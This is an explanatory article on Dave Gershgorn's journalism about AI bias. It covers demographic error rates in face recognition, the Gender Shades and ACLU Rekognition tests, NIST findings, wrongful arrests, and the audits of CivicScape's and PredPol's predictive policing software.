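# Dave Gershgorn's reporting on AI bias and algorithmic discrimination

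## Who Dave Gershgorn is and how he explained AI bias

Dave Gershgorn is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence (AI) for the business news site Quartz from August 2016 until 2019. In those years, researchers, campaigners and reporters showed a wide public that AI systems make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, or treat some groups worse. This is usually called AI bias, and also algorithmic discrimination when it deprives someone of a job or their freedom. Gershgorn wrote about bias in face recognition, in hiring, and in the software that police, courts and government agencies use.

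### Career and outlets

Gershgorn studied journalism at Indiana University of Pennsylvania and the City University of New York. He worked as a news assistant at The New York Times and as assistant technology editor of Popular Science before he joined Quartz. In May 2019 Medium hired him for OneZero, its new technology publication, as Roush reported in *Quartz’s Gershgorn hired by Medium to write for its tech publication* (2019). Gershgorn wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to covering "where AI meets society and government". According to an undated Talking Biz News notice, *Gershgorn swaps Insider for Wirecutter*, he later covered Microsoft for Insider, then left for the personal computer and networking team at Wirecutter, the product-review site of The New York Times.

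Four trade titles for public officials also reprinted his Quartz stories: Nextgov, on federal technology; Defense One, on the military; Route Fifty, on state and local government; and Government Executive, on running federal agencies. Common ownership probably explains why the reprints began. Atlantic Media launched Quartz in 2012, and its chairman, David Bradley, had owned the publisher of the four titles since 1997, according to MediaPost's *Atlantic Media's Government Executive Media Group Sells Controlling Stake*. Atlantic Media sold Quartz to the Japanese company Uzabase in July 2018, but the reprints continued for at least some months after that.

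The publisher, Government Executive Media Group, describes its readers as federal, state and local government leaders and claims in its marketing to reach nearly two million, though nobody knows how many officials opened a story about biased software. Defense One ran his report on CivicScape, a startup that published the code of its crime-forecasting software, and Route Fifty ran one on a proposal to study government algorithms like environmental hazards. The placement was apt because some of the readers would have been the people who buy such systems.

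Gershgorn was a general AI reporter who repeatedly came across bias, but it was the subject of a minority of his work, at least among the stories these editors chose. Their four archive pages hold 51 entries, or 43 different stories without duplicates. Judging by their headlines and summaries, about ten concern bias or unfair treatment by software. Others cover router passwords, the Apple Watch, the AI the Pentagon wanted to buy, and the pleasures of a good keyboard.

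### How a system can score well and fail one group

A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, called training data, while older software follows rules written by a programmer. Gershgorn explained in *The age of AI surveillance is here*, a 2017 Quartz article, that with enough pictures the software can find the patterns they share, such as the shapes and textures common to cats. In July of that year, he had also written about the history of ImageNet, the picture collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006 (Deep Dojo's *The Story Behind ImageNet* includes excerpts under his name). Li's colleagues were mostly looking for better algorithms, but she thought that even the best algorithm would work badly if its training data did not reflect the real world.

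This can affect fairness. For example, a company might test a face recognition system on 1,000 faces, most of them from group A.

| | Faces | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Group B | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 3.9% | 39 |

The company can truthfully advertise accuracy above 96%, even though members of group B get a wrong result almost one time in three. Group B makes up a tenth of the faces but accounts for 30 of the 39 errors. Finding this disparity requires calculating the error rate by group, which is the share of wrong outputs within each demographic group.

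The overall rate is an average weighted by the size of each group (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%), so it depends heavily on whom the company chose to test. With 500 faces from each group, the same software would have an overall error rate of 15.5%. With 990 from group A and 10 from group B, the expected rate would be about 1.3%.

Unrepresentative data can hide the problem during testing, as above, and help create it during training. This is because the usual training method adjusts the system to make fewer total errors, and a small group has little weight in that total. Suppose the training examples have the same mix and errors as the table, and an adjustment removes five errors from group A but adds four to group B. Total errors drop from 39 to 38, so the adjustment counts as an improvement even though group B's error rate rises to 34%.

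Real cases look much like this. A 2018 feature, Quartz's *If AI is going to be the world’s doctor*, describes a speech test for Alzheimer's disease from the Toronto startup Winterlight Labs. The test was more than 90% accurate, but it worked only for speakers of a particular Canadian dialect of English. Winterlight had collected its recordings from native English speakers in Ontario. A French speaker who paused to find an English word could look, to the software, like someone with early dementia. (The feature has no confirmed byline, so the credit belongs to Quartz and not to Gershgorn.)

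The same feature also covers a harder case, in which nobody could have worked out the error rate by group. In early 2017 a Stanford team published a system that beat dermatologists at spotting malignant skin lesions in photographs. Much of its data came from a public collection of about 13,000 images with no labels for skin type. Sebastian Thrun, one of the researchers, told Quartz that the team had not tested for differences in skin tone. A system that has seen few cases of melanoma on dark skin has had little chance to learn to recognise them. This is a problem for dark-skinned patients even if, as one defence of such collections holds, mostly white images match the people who get the disease.

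In his 2017 explainer, Gershgorn reported overall accuracy but gave no figures by group. His numbers came from MegaFace, a University of Washington project with nearly five million photos of 672,000 people. The best systems, searching among a million faces, picked the right person about 75% of the time with one guess and more than 90% of the time with ten. He wrote that "the bigger the dataset, the better the AI", which is fine as a rule of thumb but holds for a particular group only if the extra pictures include enough people from that group. A few months later, in February 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which counted the errors of commercial face-analysis software by skin type and sex together. Gershgorn's colleague Josh Horwitz wrote Quartz's news story on that study, according to MIT News.

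Bias can also enter when there are plenty of examples. A proxy is a variable, such as a postcode or a first name, that stands in for race or sex even when the designers have left these out. Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's". Goodman discusses this example in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). More data of the same kind would not have helped, because if past hiring favoured men, a tool trained on more old résumés would only learn that preference more reliably.

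The way to find either fault is an audit, a structured test of a system for errors or unequal treatment. The system's maker, a firm it hires, or an outsider can run one. *Gender Shades* was an outsider's audit. The choice of auditor matters because the auditor usually decides which groups to compare and whether anyone else sees the result.

### Two year-end surveys

Quartz published retrospectives on AI and society in December 2017 and December 2018. Only the 2018 piece is certainly Gershgorn's, because Nextgov lists it under his name. None of the four archive pages includes the 2017 piece. It covers his usual subject and may well be his, but it is safer to attribute it only to Quartz.

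In 2017 the news was that people had started organisations. Quartz (2017) listed six newcomers:

- a fund for research on AI ethics and governance, with money from Reid Hoffman, the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation
- the Partnership on AI, with Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as founding members
- a Google group that studies how people and machines interact
- an ethics unit at DeepMind, Google's sister company in London
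- the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google founded
- a proposed committee on AI at the US Department of Commerce, from a bill by Senator Maria Cantwell

Three of the six came directly from large technology companies, and employees of two such companies had started a fourth. The one government entry was a draft.

Quartz mentioned bias near the top of the piece, but as something that might happen. Research suggested that algorithms absorb bias from their data, which could mean that hiring software shuts out some applicants. Quartz didn't name any product that had treated people unfairly or give an error rate.

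The Quartz article's main concern was who would oversee AI. The lawyer Jacob Turner had compared letting Google and Facebook regulate AI to letting tobacco companies regulate cigarettes. Gary Marchant, a professor at Arizona State University, was less critical. He told Quartz that self-regulation had many problems but would be essential because traditional regulation offered few good options. He cited nanotechnology, where the chemical company DuPont had written a safety framework with an environmental group. Quartz judged that AI's only ombudsmen were "the media and outspoken academics or corporate researchers", who mostly reacted to particular blunders.

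A year later, Gershgorn listed specific blunders in a survey that survives on Nextgov as *This Year the World Woke Up to the Problems with AI Everywhere* (2018). It names three pitfalls: AI easily becomes biased, it has no set code of ethics, and putting research into the world too soon can kill people. It then goes through thirteen events month by month, nine of which concern bias.

| Kind of event | Gershgorn's entries for 2018 |
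|---|---|
| Evidence of a biased system | *Gender Shades* (February); Reuters on Amazon's recruiting tool (October) |
| Questions and warnings in Congress | a hearing (February); letters to federal agencies (September) |
| Responses from companies | bias-detection tools from Facebook (May), Google and IBM (September); Microsoft's call for regulation of bias in face recognition, and Google Translate's repair of gendered pronouns (December) |
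| Events not mainly about bias | a report on malicious uses of AI (February); a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car (March); experts' doubts about the social science behind some AI, and draft EU ethics guidelines (December) |

More of the bias entries are company responses than demonstrations of harm, and the responses are hard to judge from the list. Gershgorn was right to write that Google Translate "claims" to have fixed its pronouns. He doesn't apply the same caution to the tools from Facebook, Google and IBM, though having a tool for finding bias doesn't mean a company has found or removed any. He also thought that much of the year's change in mood centered on the Uber crash, which had nothing to do with unequal treatment.

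The list oddly omits two stories he had reported that summer. One was the ACLU's test of Amazon's face recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots, and the other was California's law replacing cash bail with algorithms. The list also leaves out Cambridge Analytica, the political data firm that gathered personal information from Facebook, although AI Now counted it among the year's scandals, according to WHYY's *Did 2018 usher in a creeping tech dystopia?* (2018). That omission is easier to explain than the other two if the subject is faulty AI and not the technology industry in general.

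For the survey, Gershgorn also interviewed Rumman Chowdhury, who led work on responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture. Chowdhury told him that 25% of companies had to overhaul their systems completely at least once a month because of bias, inconsistent results or uncertainty. She called this "ethical debt", meaning that a company that skips the ethics at the start has to repair its systems later. The 25% figure warrants caution because Gershgorn doesn't report which companies Accenture asked, or how many, and Accenture sells advice on this problem.

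Between the two Decembers, bias went from a risk described in the research literature to a list of dated events involving named companies. Gershgorn was responsible for little of this change. As the 2017 survey had predicted, the new organisations began to publish, and one of them produced the *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues) that December. Nieman Lab's *Algorithms and the Reflexive Turn* describes other American newsrooms also turning from enthusiasm for Silicon Valley to critical coverage at about the same time.

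### What kind of journalism this was, and what is left of it

Most of Gershgorn's bias stories are short news reports on other people's work, such as the ACLU's test, a set of letters from senators, or a warning from more than 50 experts to the Department of Homeland Security about automated "extreme vetting". He told readers what the work contained and why it mattered, often relying on a single source. Such a story is about as good as the work it reports, but readers can usually find that work and check it.

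He also did original reporting, such as the Chowdhury interview. With Justin Rohrlich, another Quartz reporter, he wrote about surveillance cameras that the Drug Enforcement Administration and the immigration agency ICE had hidden in streetlights. His investigative reporting seems to have focused more on surveillance than on bias.

Much of this work can still be read, with some patience. Nieman Lab reported Quartz's third sale in 2022. After a fourth, in April 2025, ten of Quartz's twelve newsroom employees lost their jobs. The surveillance explainer was still on the site in July 2026 with Gershgorn's byline, but its only date was "Updated July 20, 2022", about five years after the events it presents as news. The reprints are often better copies, and Nextgov has the complete 2018 survey. Their editors sometimes changed the headlines, so one story about tampering with training data appears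 in the archives under two slightly different titles.

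## Face recognition that fails some groups more than others

Gershgorn's stories on biased face software drew on two outside tests published in 2018. One counted how often commercial software mistook women for men or men for women. The other counted how often Amazon's software mistook members of Congress for people in arrest photos. The tests measured different abilities, but press coverage, including his, tended to conflate them.

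### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Such software guesses from a photo whether a person is male or female. None of the three companies described its training data or gave accuracy figures on the usual benchmarks.

Buolamwini and Gebru's test photos were official portraits of 1,270 legislators from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale that doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker. The scale is crude at the dark end, since three of its six types can describe people whom others see as white. But sorting people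 by race has problems too, because racial categories differ from country to country and skin colour varies a lot within each.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

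Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the product. Skin colour alone can't explain this, because Face++ did about as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

Photo quality was not the main cause of the errors. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, and cameras often expose light skin better, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistently good and covered the widest range of skin types. There Microsoft's software made no mistakes on men or on lighter-skinned women, but still got 23.8% of darker-skinned women wrong. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin might go together with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman, that the companies' training data rarely included.

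They also counted who was in two older face datasets. IJB-A, which the US government released in 2015, was explicitly meant to be geographically diverse, yet 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives the 4.4% to the other dataset.) In Adience, a benchmark for guessing age and gender, the figures were 86.2% and 7.4%. Software could fail on every darker-skinned woman in IJB-A and still score above 95%. These datasets don't show what the three companies had trained their software on, though, which outsiders could not see.

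Buolamwini and Gebru sent the paper to the companies in December 2017, about two months before its public release, with the companies' names removed. Quartz reported the replies. IBM had spent nine months on a new version with different training data, and its own test on a similar set of faces found an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, but the statement Quartz quoted contains no figure. Megvii did not answer.

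### Guessing a person's sex and recognising a person

A gender classifier takes one photo and picks one of two answers. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of 35% is very poor. Face recognition compares two photos and scores how alike they are. Verification compares a person's face with a single photo, such as a traveller's passport photo. Identification compares a photo with every face in a database, called a gallery, which may hold millions.

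Software can label a woman as male and still correctly match two pictures of her, or label two women correctly and then confuse them with each other. No formula converts the error rate for labeling gender into the error rate for identifying people, and Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work. Their study was a good reason to test face recognition by group, but it does not show that police software misidentifies a third of Black women.

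### Gershgorn's story on Kairos, and the retest

In June 2018, Gershgorn's *Facial Recognition Company CEO* reported a warning from Brian Brackeen, who ran the face recognition company Kairos. Brackeen had written in TechCrunch that the technology was not ready for police work because, in his experience, the systems had been trained on too few people of colour. Gershgorn mostly summarised the editorial, but added that companies were improving their software, "mainly after a study from MIT Media Lab" had found large gaps between white men and women of colour.

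That study is *Gender Shades*, but Gershgorn named neither of its two researchers and didn't mention that it tested gender classification. Because his story was about police identifying the wrong person, most readers would have assumed that the study measured how often face recognition makes that mistake. He also credited only MIT, which hid Gebru's employment at Microsoft, one of the companies tested. He seems to have drawn on the researchers' study rather than interviewed them.

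He also accepted one of Brackeen's examples too easily. Brackeen feared that software trained mostly on pictures of Black suspects would learn to treat Black men as threats, and Gershgorn thought this "could be a reality" because police data are so biased. But a system that compares faces doesn't learn who is dangerous. That would take a different product, trained to label people as suspects.

On the day of the story, Microsoft announced that it had cut error rates for darker-skinned people by "up to 20 times". Gershgorn rightly wrote that the company was "claiming" this. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products on the same portraits, added products from Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing*.

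| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not in the test | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not in the test | 31.4% | 8.7% |

Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen about fourteenfold, so "up to 20 times" was not absurd as a best case. IBM had improved much less than it had told Buolamwini and Gebru. It had calculated its 3.5% error rate using only answers in which its software had at least 99% confidence, while the retest counted every answer. Brackeen was right about his own product. Kairos misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men.

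The three companies named in the first study did far better than the two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos. This suggests that public naming works but doesn't prove it, because nobody had measured the newcomers in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The published paper also contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set and tune its software to it. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited them, so companies may fix only what auditors test.

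### The ACLU's test of Amazon Rekognition

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes an ACLU test of face identification that cost $12.33. Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, and colleagues loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and searched them for every member of the House and Senate. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to someone else's arrest photo.

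People of colour accounted for 39% of the false matches and 20% of Congress, according to Connecticut Public (2018). With 535 seats, this gives approximate error rates by group:

| | Members | False matches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 107 | 11 | 10% |
| White members | 428 | 17 | 4% |

If the software's errors had fallen on 28 people at random, the chance of this many being people of colour would have been only a little more than 1 in 100, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

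Amazon had a better objection to the choice of gallery. It argued that if the arrest photos contained a disproportionate number of people of colour, members of colour would have more potential lookalikes and so more false matches, even with equally accurate software. Snow did not publish the racial mix of the photos, but the results for women suggest that Amazon had a point. Only one of the 28 falsely matched members was a woman, Norma Torres of California, although women held about a fifth of the seats. Roll Call's *Amazon Facial Recognition Mistakes 28 Members in Mugshot Test* (2018) concluded that Rekognition "identified women much more accurately". A more likely explanation is that most of the people in the arrest photos were men. The same effect could account for some of the racial gap, but the test alone isn't enough to determine how much.

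A search is also more likely to end in a false match when the gallery is larger. The software compared each member's face with 25,000 others, for about 13 million comparisons in total. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the software made about two errors per million comparisons, but 5% of searches still ended in a false match. With a gallery ten times larger and the same settings, about 40% of searches would, assuming the chance of error per comparison stayed the same.

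Amazon objected mainly to the ACLU's similarity threshold of 80%. The threshold is the score above which the system reports a match, and raising it produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), Amazon said that 80% was suitable for finding celebrities on social media and that its documentation recommended 99% for police work. The ACLU answered that 80% was the only default, that Rekognition did not prompt users to state their purpose, and that Amazon's own website showed an 80% setting for verifying people by their faces.

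The ACLU had the better argument about the product as sold, since plenty of customers never change a default. But Snow published results for only one threshold, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 28 false matches would have remained at 99%. Nor does a score of 80% mean that a match has an 80% chance of being right. Each developer invents its own scale, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores as probabilities. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency.)

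In many police investigations the threshold hardly matters. As NIST describes the practice, the software can list the most similar faces, whatever their scores, and leave a person to choose among them. Amazon's other defence also depended on what the officer did with the results. MIT Technology Review's *Lawmakers will look more closely at facial-recognition software* reported Amazon's position that police should use the tool only to "narrow the field".

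Gershgorn covered the test within days, in a story still available as Defense One's *The ACLU Used Amazon’s Facial Recognition* (2018). He included Amazon's objection, taken from BuzzFeed News, and Snow's reply that the test used the default settings. He reported that false matches were more common for members of colour but gave neither the 39% nor the 20%, so readers couldn't judge the size of the gap. He also wrote that the ACLU had "trained" Rekognition on the arrest photos, when it had only searched them. If the ACLU had trained the system, the errors might have been its own fault. In the full headline, the software labels members of Congress "as Criminals", though an arrest photo proves only that someone was arrested.

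Testing the software on lawmakers was shrewd because they could press Amazon for answers. Two of the 28 who were misidentified, Jimmy Gomez and John Lewis, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to ask for a meeting, and Gershgorn updated his story with their letter. Lawmakers also asked how Amazon had tested for accuracy and bias and which government agencies were customers, according to The New York Times' *Amazon’s Facial Recognition Wrongly Identifies 28 Lawmakers, A.C.L.U. Says* (2018). In June 2020, amid protests over racial justice, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, Microsoft ruled out sales to police until Congress regulated the technology, and IBM left the face recognition market.

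### What NIST has measured since

At the end of 2019, NIST published the large test of face recognition by demographic group that had been missing in 2018. It covered 189 algorithms from most of the industry. When the software compared two photos, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

The method avoids the problem with the ACLU's gallery. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the testers compare good photos of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and count how often the software matches them. Each algorithm has one fixed threshold, set so that it wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. Region of birth is an imperfect proxy for race.

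The Federation of American Scientists analyzed the table from March 2025 and found that, among the ten best systems, the false match rate averaged about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. The top system wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Figures for such narrow groups are noisy, and mislabelled photos inflate some of them. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. Klare may have information that NIST lacks, but no published test supports that figure, and Klare's employer sells the software.

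NIST also tests searches of a gallery, and its December 2025 slides give examples. One system returned false matches about 19 times as often for West African women as for Eastern European women. In another example, the rate was 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while in a third the rates stayed within a factor of three. The gallery has about 94,000 East Asian women, 28,000 Eastern European women and 11,000 West African women. If false matches mostly fall within a person's own group, a rough correction for these numbers changes the 200 to about 60 and the 19 to about 50. So Amazon was right that the gallery distorts such results, but a large gap remains in these two examples after the correction.

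Meanwhile, face recognition systems have become much more accurate for everyone. The best one in January 2025 missed about one true match in 800 on good frontal photos. When two groups' error rates are both tiny, a large ratio between them may not matter for unlocking a phone. It matters more for a blurred still from a shop camera, where errors of every kind are far more common and nobody has a large labelled test set for measuring them by group.

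### Whether better data solves the problem

Brackeen thought the systems lacked data on people of colour, and IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all said better data was a large part of the remedy. There is decent evidence for this. Western algorithms have done better on white faces than on East Asian ones, and East Asian algorithms the reverse, as one would expect if each had learned mostly from local faces. The 2018 retest also showed that companies could shrink a gap within months once they tried.

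But balancing a dataset is hard. One dataset, BUPT-Balancedface, has equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian faces. Other researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the pictures, a difference that software could detect. The four categories are also debatable, including whether Chinese and Japanese faces should count as one group. And the federation found no steady progress among leading developers that submitted several versions to NIST between 2018 and 2026. Some reduced the gap between groups a good deal, while for others it grew.

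Collecting more faces raises a problem of consent. After *Gender Shades*, IBM built a more varied dataset from photos on the sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face recognition. Buolamwini has since argued that accuracy is not the only concern, saying in a 2025 interview on PRINT's *Design Matters* that "accurate systems can be abused". Quartz had similarly argued in 2018 that software that recognises everyone equally well can still be used in a biased decision.

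More data also can't fix a task that has no reliable right answer. Face matching has one, because two photos either show the same person or they don't. Emotion recognition, which the company Affectiva sells, is less clear-cut, because people can smile when they are miserable. Software might agree with human labellers equally often for every group and still be wrong about what people feel. Buolamwini and Gebru also mention Faception, an Israeli company that claims to read a person's propensity to crime from their face. Before comparing how well that product works for different groups, one would need to establish that it works for anyone.

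### Wrongful arrests

By March 2026 the federation had counted at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, after false matches in the United States. Three months later CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. Both counts are minimums, since a case usually becomes public only when the person sues or finds a reporter. Neither can be used to calculate error rates by group, because nobody knows how many searches police run or on whom. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years of using it.

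Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault after software matched him to a grainy image of a hooded, partly hidden face. Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. In July 2025 US marshals arrested a Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting. She was suspected of bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and spent nearly six months in jail. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Lipps is white, and her case shows that a group's lower false match rate is not much protection when police skip the ordinary checks.

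Amazon had relied on those checks in 2018 when it told police to use matches only to narrow the field. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had such a rule, which said that a match was a lead and could not establish a suspect's identity. Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit accuses a Florence detective of arresting him for check fraud in 2024 based on a match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in November 2026. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The detective's liability is still undecided.

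## Software used by police, courts and government agencies

Gershgorn's stories about police and government software were mostly about whether the public could find out how it worked, because outsiders usually can't buy a police department's crime forecasts to test them. By contrast, the ACLU could rent Amazon's face recognition service and test it for $12.33.

### CivicScape's published code

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved. In March 2017, Gershgorn reported that CivicScape, a predictive policing startup, had put its code and documents on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Defense One reprinted his story as *Software Used to Predict Crime Can Now Be Scoured for Bias*. CivicScape's software gave small areas of a city risk scores, which police could use to decide where to patrol. The company said it used no data on race or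 ethnicity and filtered out low-level drug crimes.

Filtering out drug crimes made sense because possession arrests depend heavily on whom the police search. CivicScape's documents cited ACLU figures showing that Black and white Americans used marijuana at about the same rate, but Black Americans were 3.73 times as likely to be arrested for possession. Leaving out race achieves less because an address can be a proxy for it, as CivicScape acknowledged in the same documents.

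Gershgorn's source for the news that the startup CivicScape had published its code online was Government Technology's *Predictive Policing Startup Publishes Code Online, Seeks to Address Bias*. He added a 2016 ACLU demand for "in-depth, independent, and ongoing scrutiny" of vendors, and cautioned that one startup's openness was "not an assurance" that predictive policing could be made fair. He was right, but he overlooked better support in the Government Technology article, where Ezekiel Edwards of the ACLU welcomed CivicScape's openness but said he was "not convinced" its tool would be fairer than earlier ones. Gershgorn also wrote that the company had released its "algorithm and data", but the release contained no police data.

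### How patrols can mislead a forecast

The software learns from police records, and police can record only the crimes they hear about or see. Patrolling an area therefore produces records that raise its crime forecast, which brings more patrols.

Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 100 crimes a month. The police have ten patrols and, out of habit, send six to East and four to West. Each patrol records five crimes a month. Every month, the software moves one patrol to whichever district has more recorded crime.

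| Month | Patrols in East | Patrols in West | Crimes recorded in East | Crimes recorded in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 |

By the fourth month, East appears to have nine times as much crime as West, although both have the same amount. The forecasts also look accurate, because the police find more crime where the software sends them.

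The size of the effect depends on the software's design. If it divided patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the split would stay at six to four. If residents of each district also phoned in 20 crimes a month, East would have 50 records and West 40. A proportional split would then give East about 5.6 patrols, and the gap would slowly close. This assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to call the police, and it ignores any crimes the patrols prevent.

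The news site The Markup describes a 2016 simulation of the problem by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They fed drug crime records from Oakland, California, into an algorithm published by PredPol, a larger competitor of CivicScape. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys showed that people of all races used drugs at similar rates. No officer acted on these forecasts, but PredPol's founders acknowledged in a 2018 paper that software like theirs can create a feedback loop.

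### What outsiders found in CivicScape's code

CivicScape had invited outsiders to check its work, on the theory that "many eyes make our tools better". Eight years later, *Can Open-Source Fix Predictive Policing?* (Ciston, Mann and colleagues, Digital Humanities Quarterly, 2025) examined the code closely and found that CivicScape had posted a demonstration version, without the changes it made for each police department. The release had no input data, so anyone who wanted to run the code had to find or invent some. It also had no edit history to show how the programmers had reached their decisions.

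They could still learn from it that one file processes calls to 311, Philadelphia's number for non-emergency complaints. The file counts reports of graffiti, illegal dumping, abandoned cars and broken street lights, but not potholes or rats. Ciston and colleagues objected that many of these complaints have little to do with crime, and that callers don't know they may be adding to a police forecast.

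Their main example was complaints about street trees, which they thought were more likely to come from people who care about their neighbourhood. But in the lines they print, the program marks each tree complaint and then leaves trees out of all its totals. Unless another file includes them, tree complaints never reached the forecast. They also objected that every complaint has equal weight. That is true of the overall total, but the program also keeps a separate total for each category, so a model could learn to treat graffiti and traffic differently. These slips are a decent argument for publishing code, because it lets readers check the critics as well as the company.

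Even the complete code wouldn't show which neighbourhoods the software singled out, because that also depends on the police records. Ciston and colleagues explain that US police can usually refuse public requests for such material by citing trade secrets, privacy or the need to protect their methods.

### PredPol's leaked forecasts

In December 2021 The Markup and Gizmodo published the kind of audit that was not possible with CivicScape's code. It used millions of forecasts that PredPol had left in online storage without a password, linked from a page on the Los Angeles police website. Each forecast covered one police shift and a 500-by-500-foot box on the map. PredPol calculated the forecasts from the type, place and time of past crime reports, and advised officers to spend their free time during the shift in the boxes.

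The reporters kept 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US police agencies, dated February 2018 to January 2021. They matched each one to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the race and income of residents in the most and least targeted areas. The most targeted areas tended to have more Black, Latino and poor residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in areas with fewer forecasts than the median, or none. The same was true of Black residents in four jurisdictions and Latino residents in seven. In Elgin, Illinois, PredPol made 2,900 forecasts in 29 months for one low-income housing complex, compared with 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.

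This is good evidence that the forecasts fell unequally, but The Markup did not test whether they were accurate, and accurate forecasts would also fall unequally if crime did. The reporters also did not observe the feedback loop. In the 11 places that released arrest records, arrest rates in the targeted areas were about the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime that day. Officers may have ignored the forecasts or patrolled those areas anyway. Almost every department refused to release the data that could show which explanation is right.

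PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "incomplete" and "erroneous", but the company accepted that the reports appeared to be its own. Most of the errors he named were forecasts from outside the contract dates, which the reporters had already removed. He also argued that the software was unbiased because it relied on crimes reported by victims. Such reports could dampen a feedback loop, but only if victims everywhere report crime equally often. Federal surveys show that white victims are less likely to report violent crime than Black or Latino victims. The police records could also include incidents that officers, rather than victims, had reported. Four agencies used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, against the company's advice, and reading the software's code would not have revealed this.

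In a 2018 paper, the founders had estimated that in Indianapolis the software would have sent two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents as to white ones. They had also found a way to reduce the gap, with some loss of accuracy. MacDonald made a stronger argument when he said the company did not adopt this method because it would "reduce the protection" of neighbourhoods where people were most at risk. That is reasonable if patrols prevent burglaries with little harm to residents, but if they mainly lead to stops and arrests for minor offences, the extra attention is a burden.

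There was little evidence that PredPol prevented crime. Property crime fell 9% in the Los Angeles division that first tried the algorithm and rose slightly elsewhere in the city, but the police department's inspector general later couldn't determine whether the software worked. PredPol's founders reported that in Los Angeles, people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This is some evidence that the software didn't make policing worse, but it could still have left existing racial bias in place.

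### Where police use stands in 2026

By the end of 2021, only 15 of the 38 agencies were still PredPol customers, and two of those were paying for the software but had stopped using it. Los Angeles had dropped it in 2020, citing its budget. Many cities have since begun to ban predictive policing, according to Ciston and colleagues.

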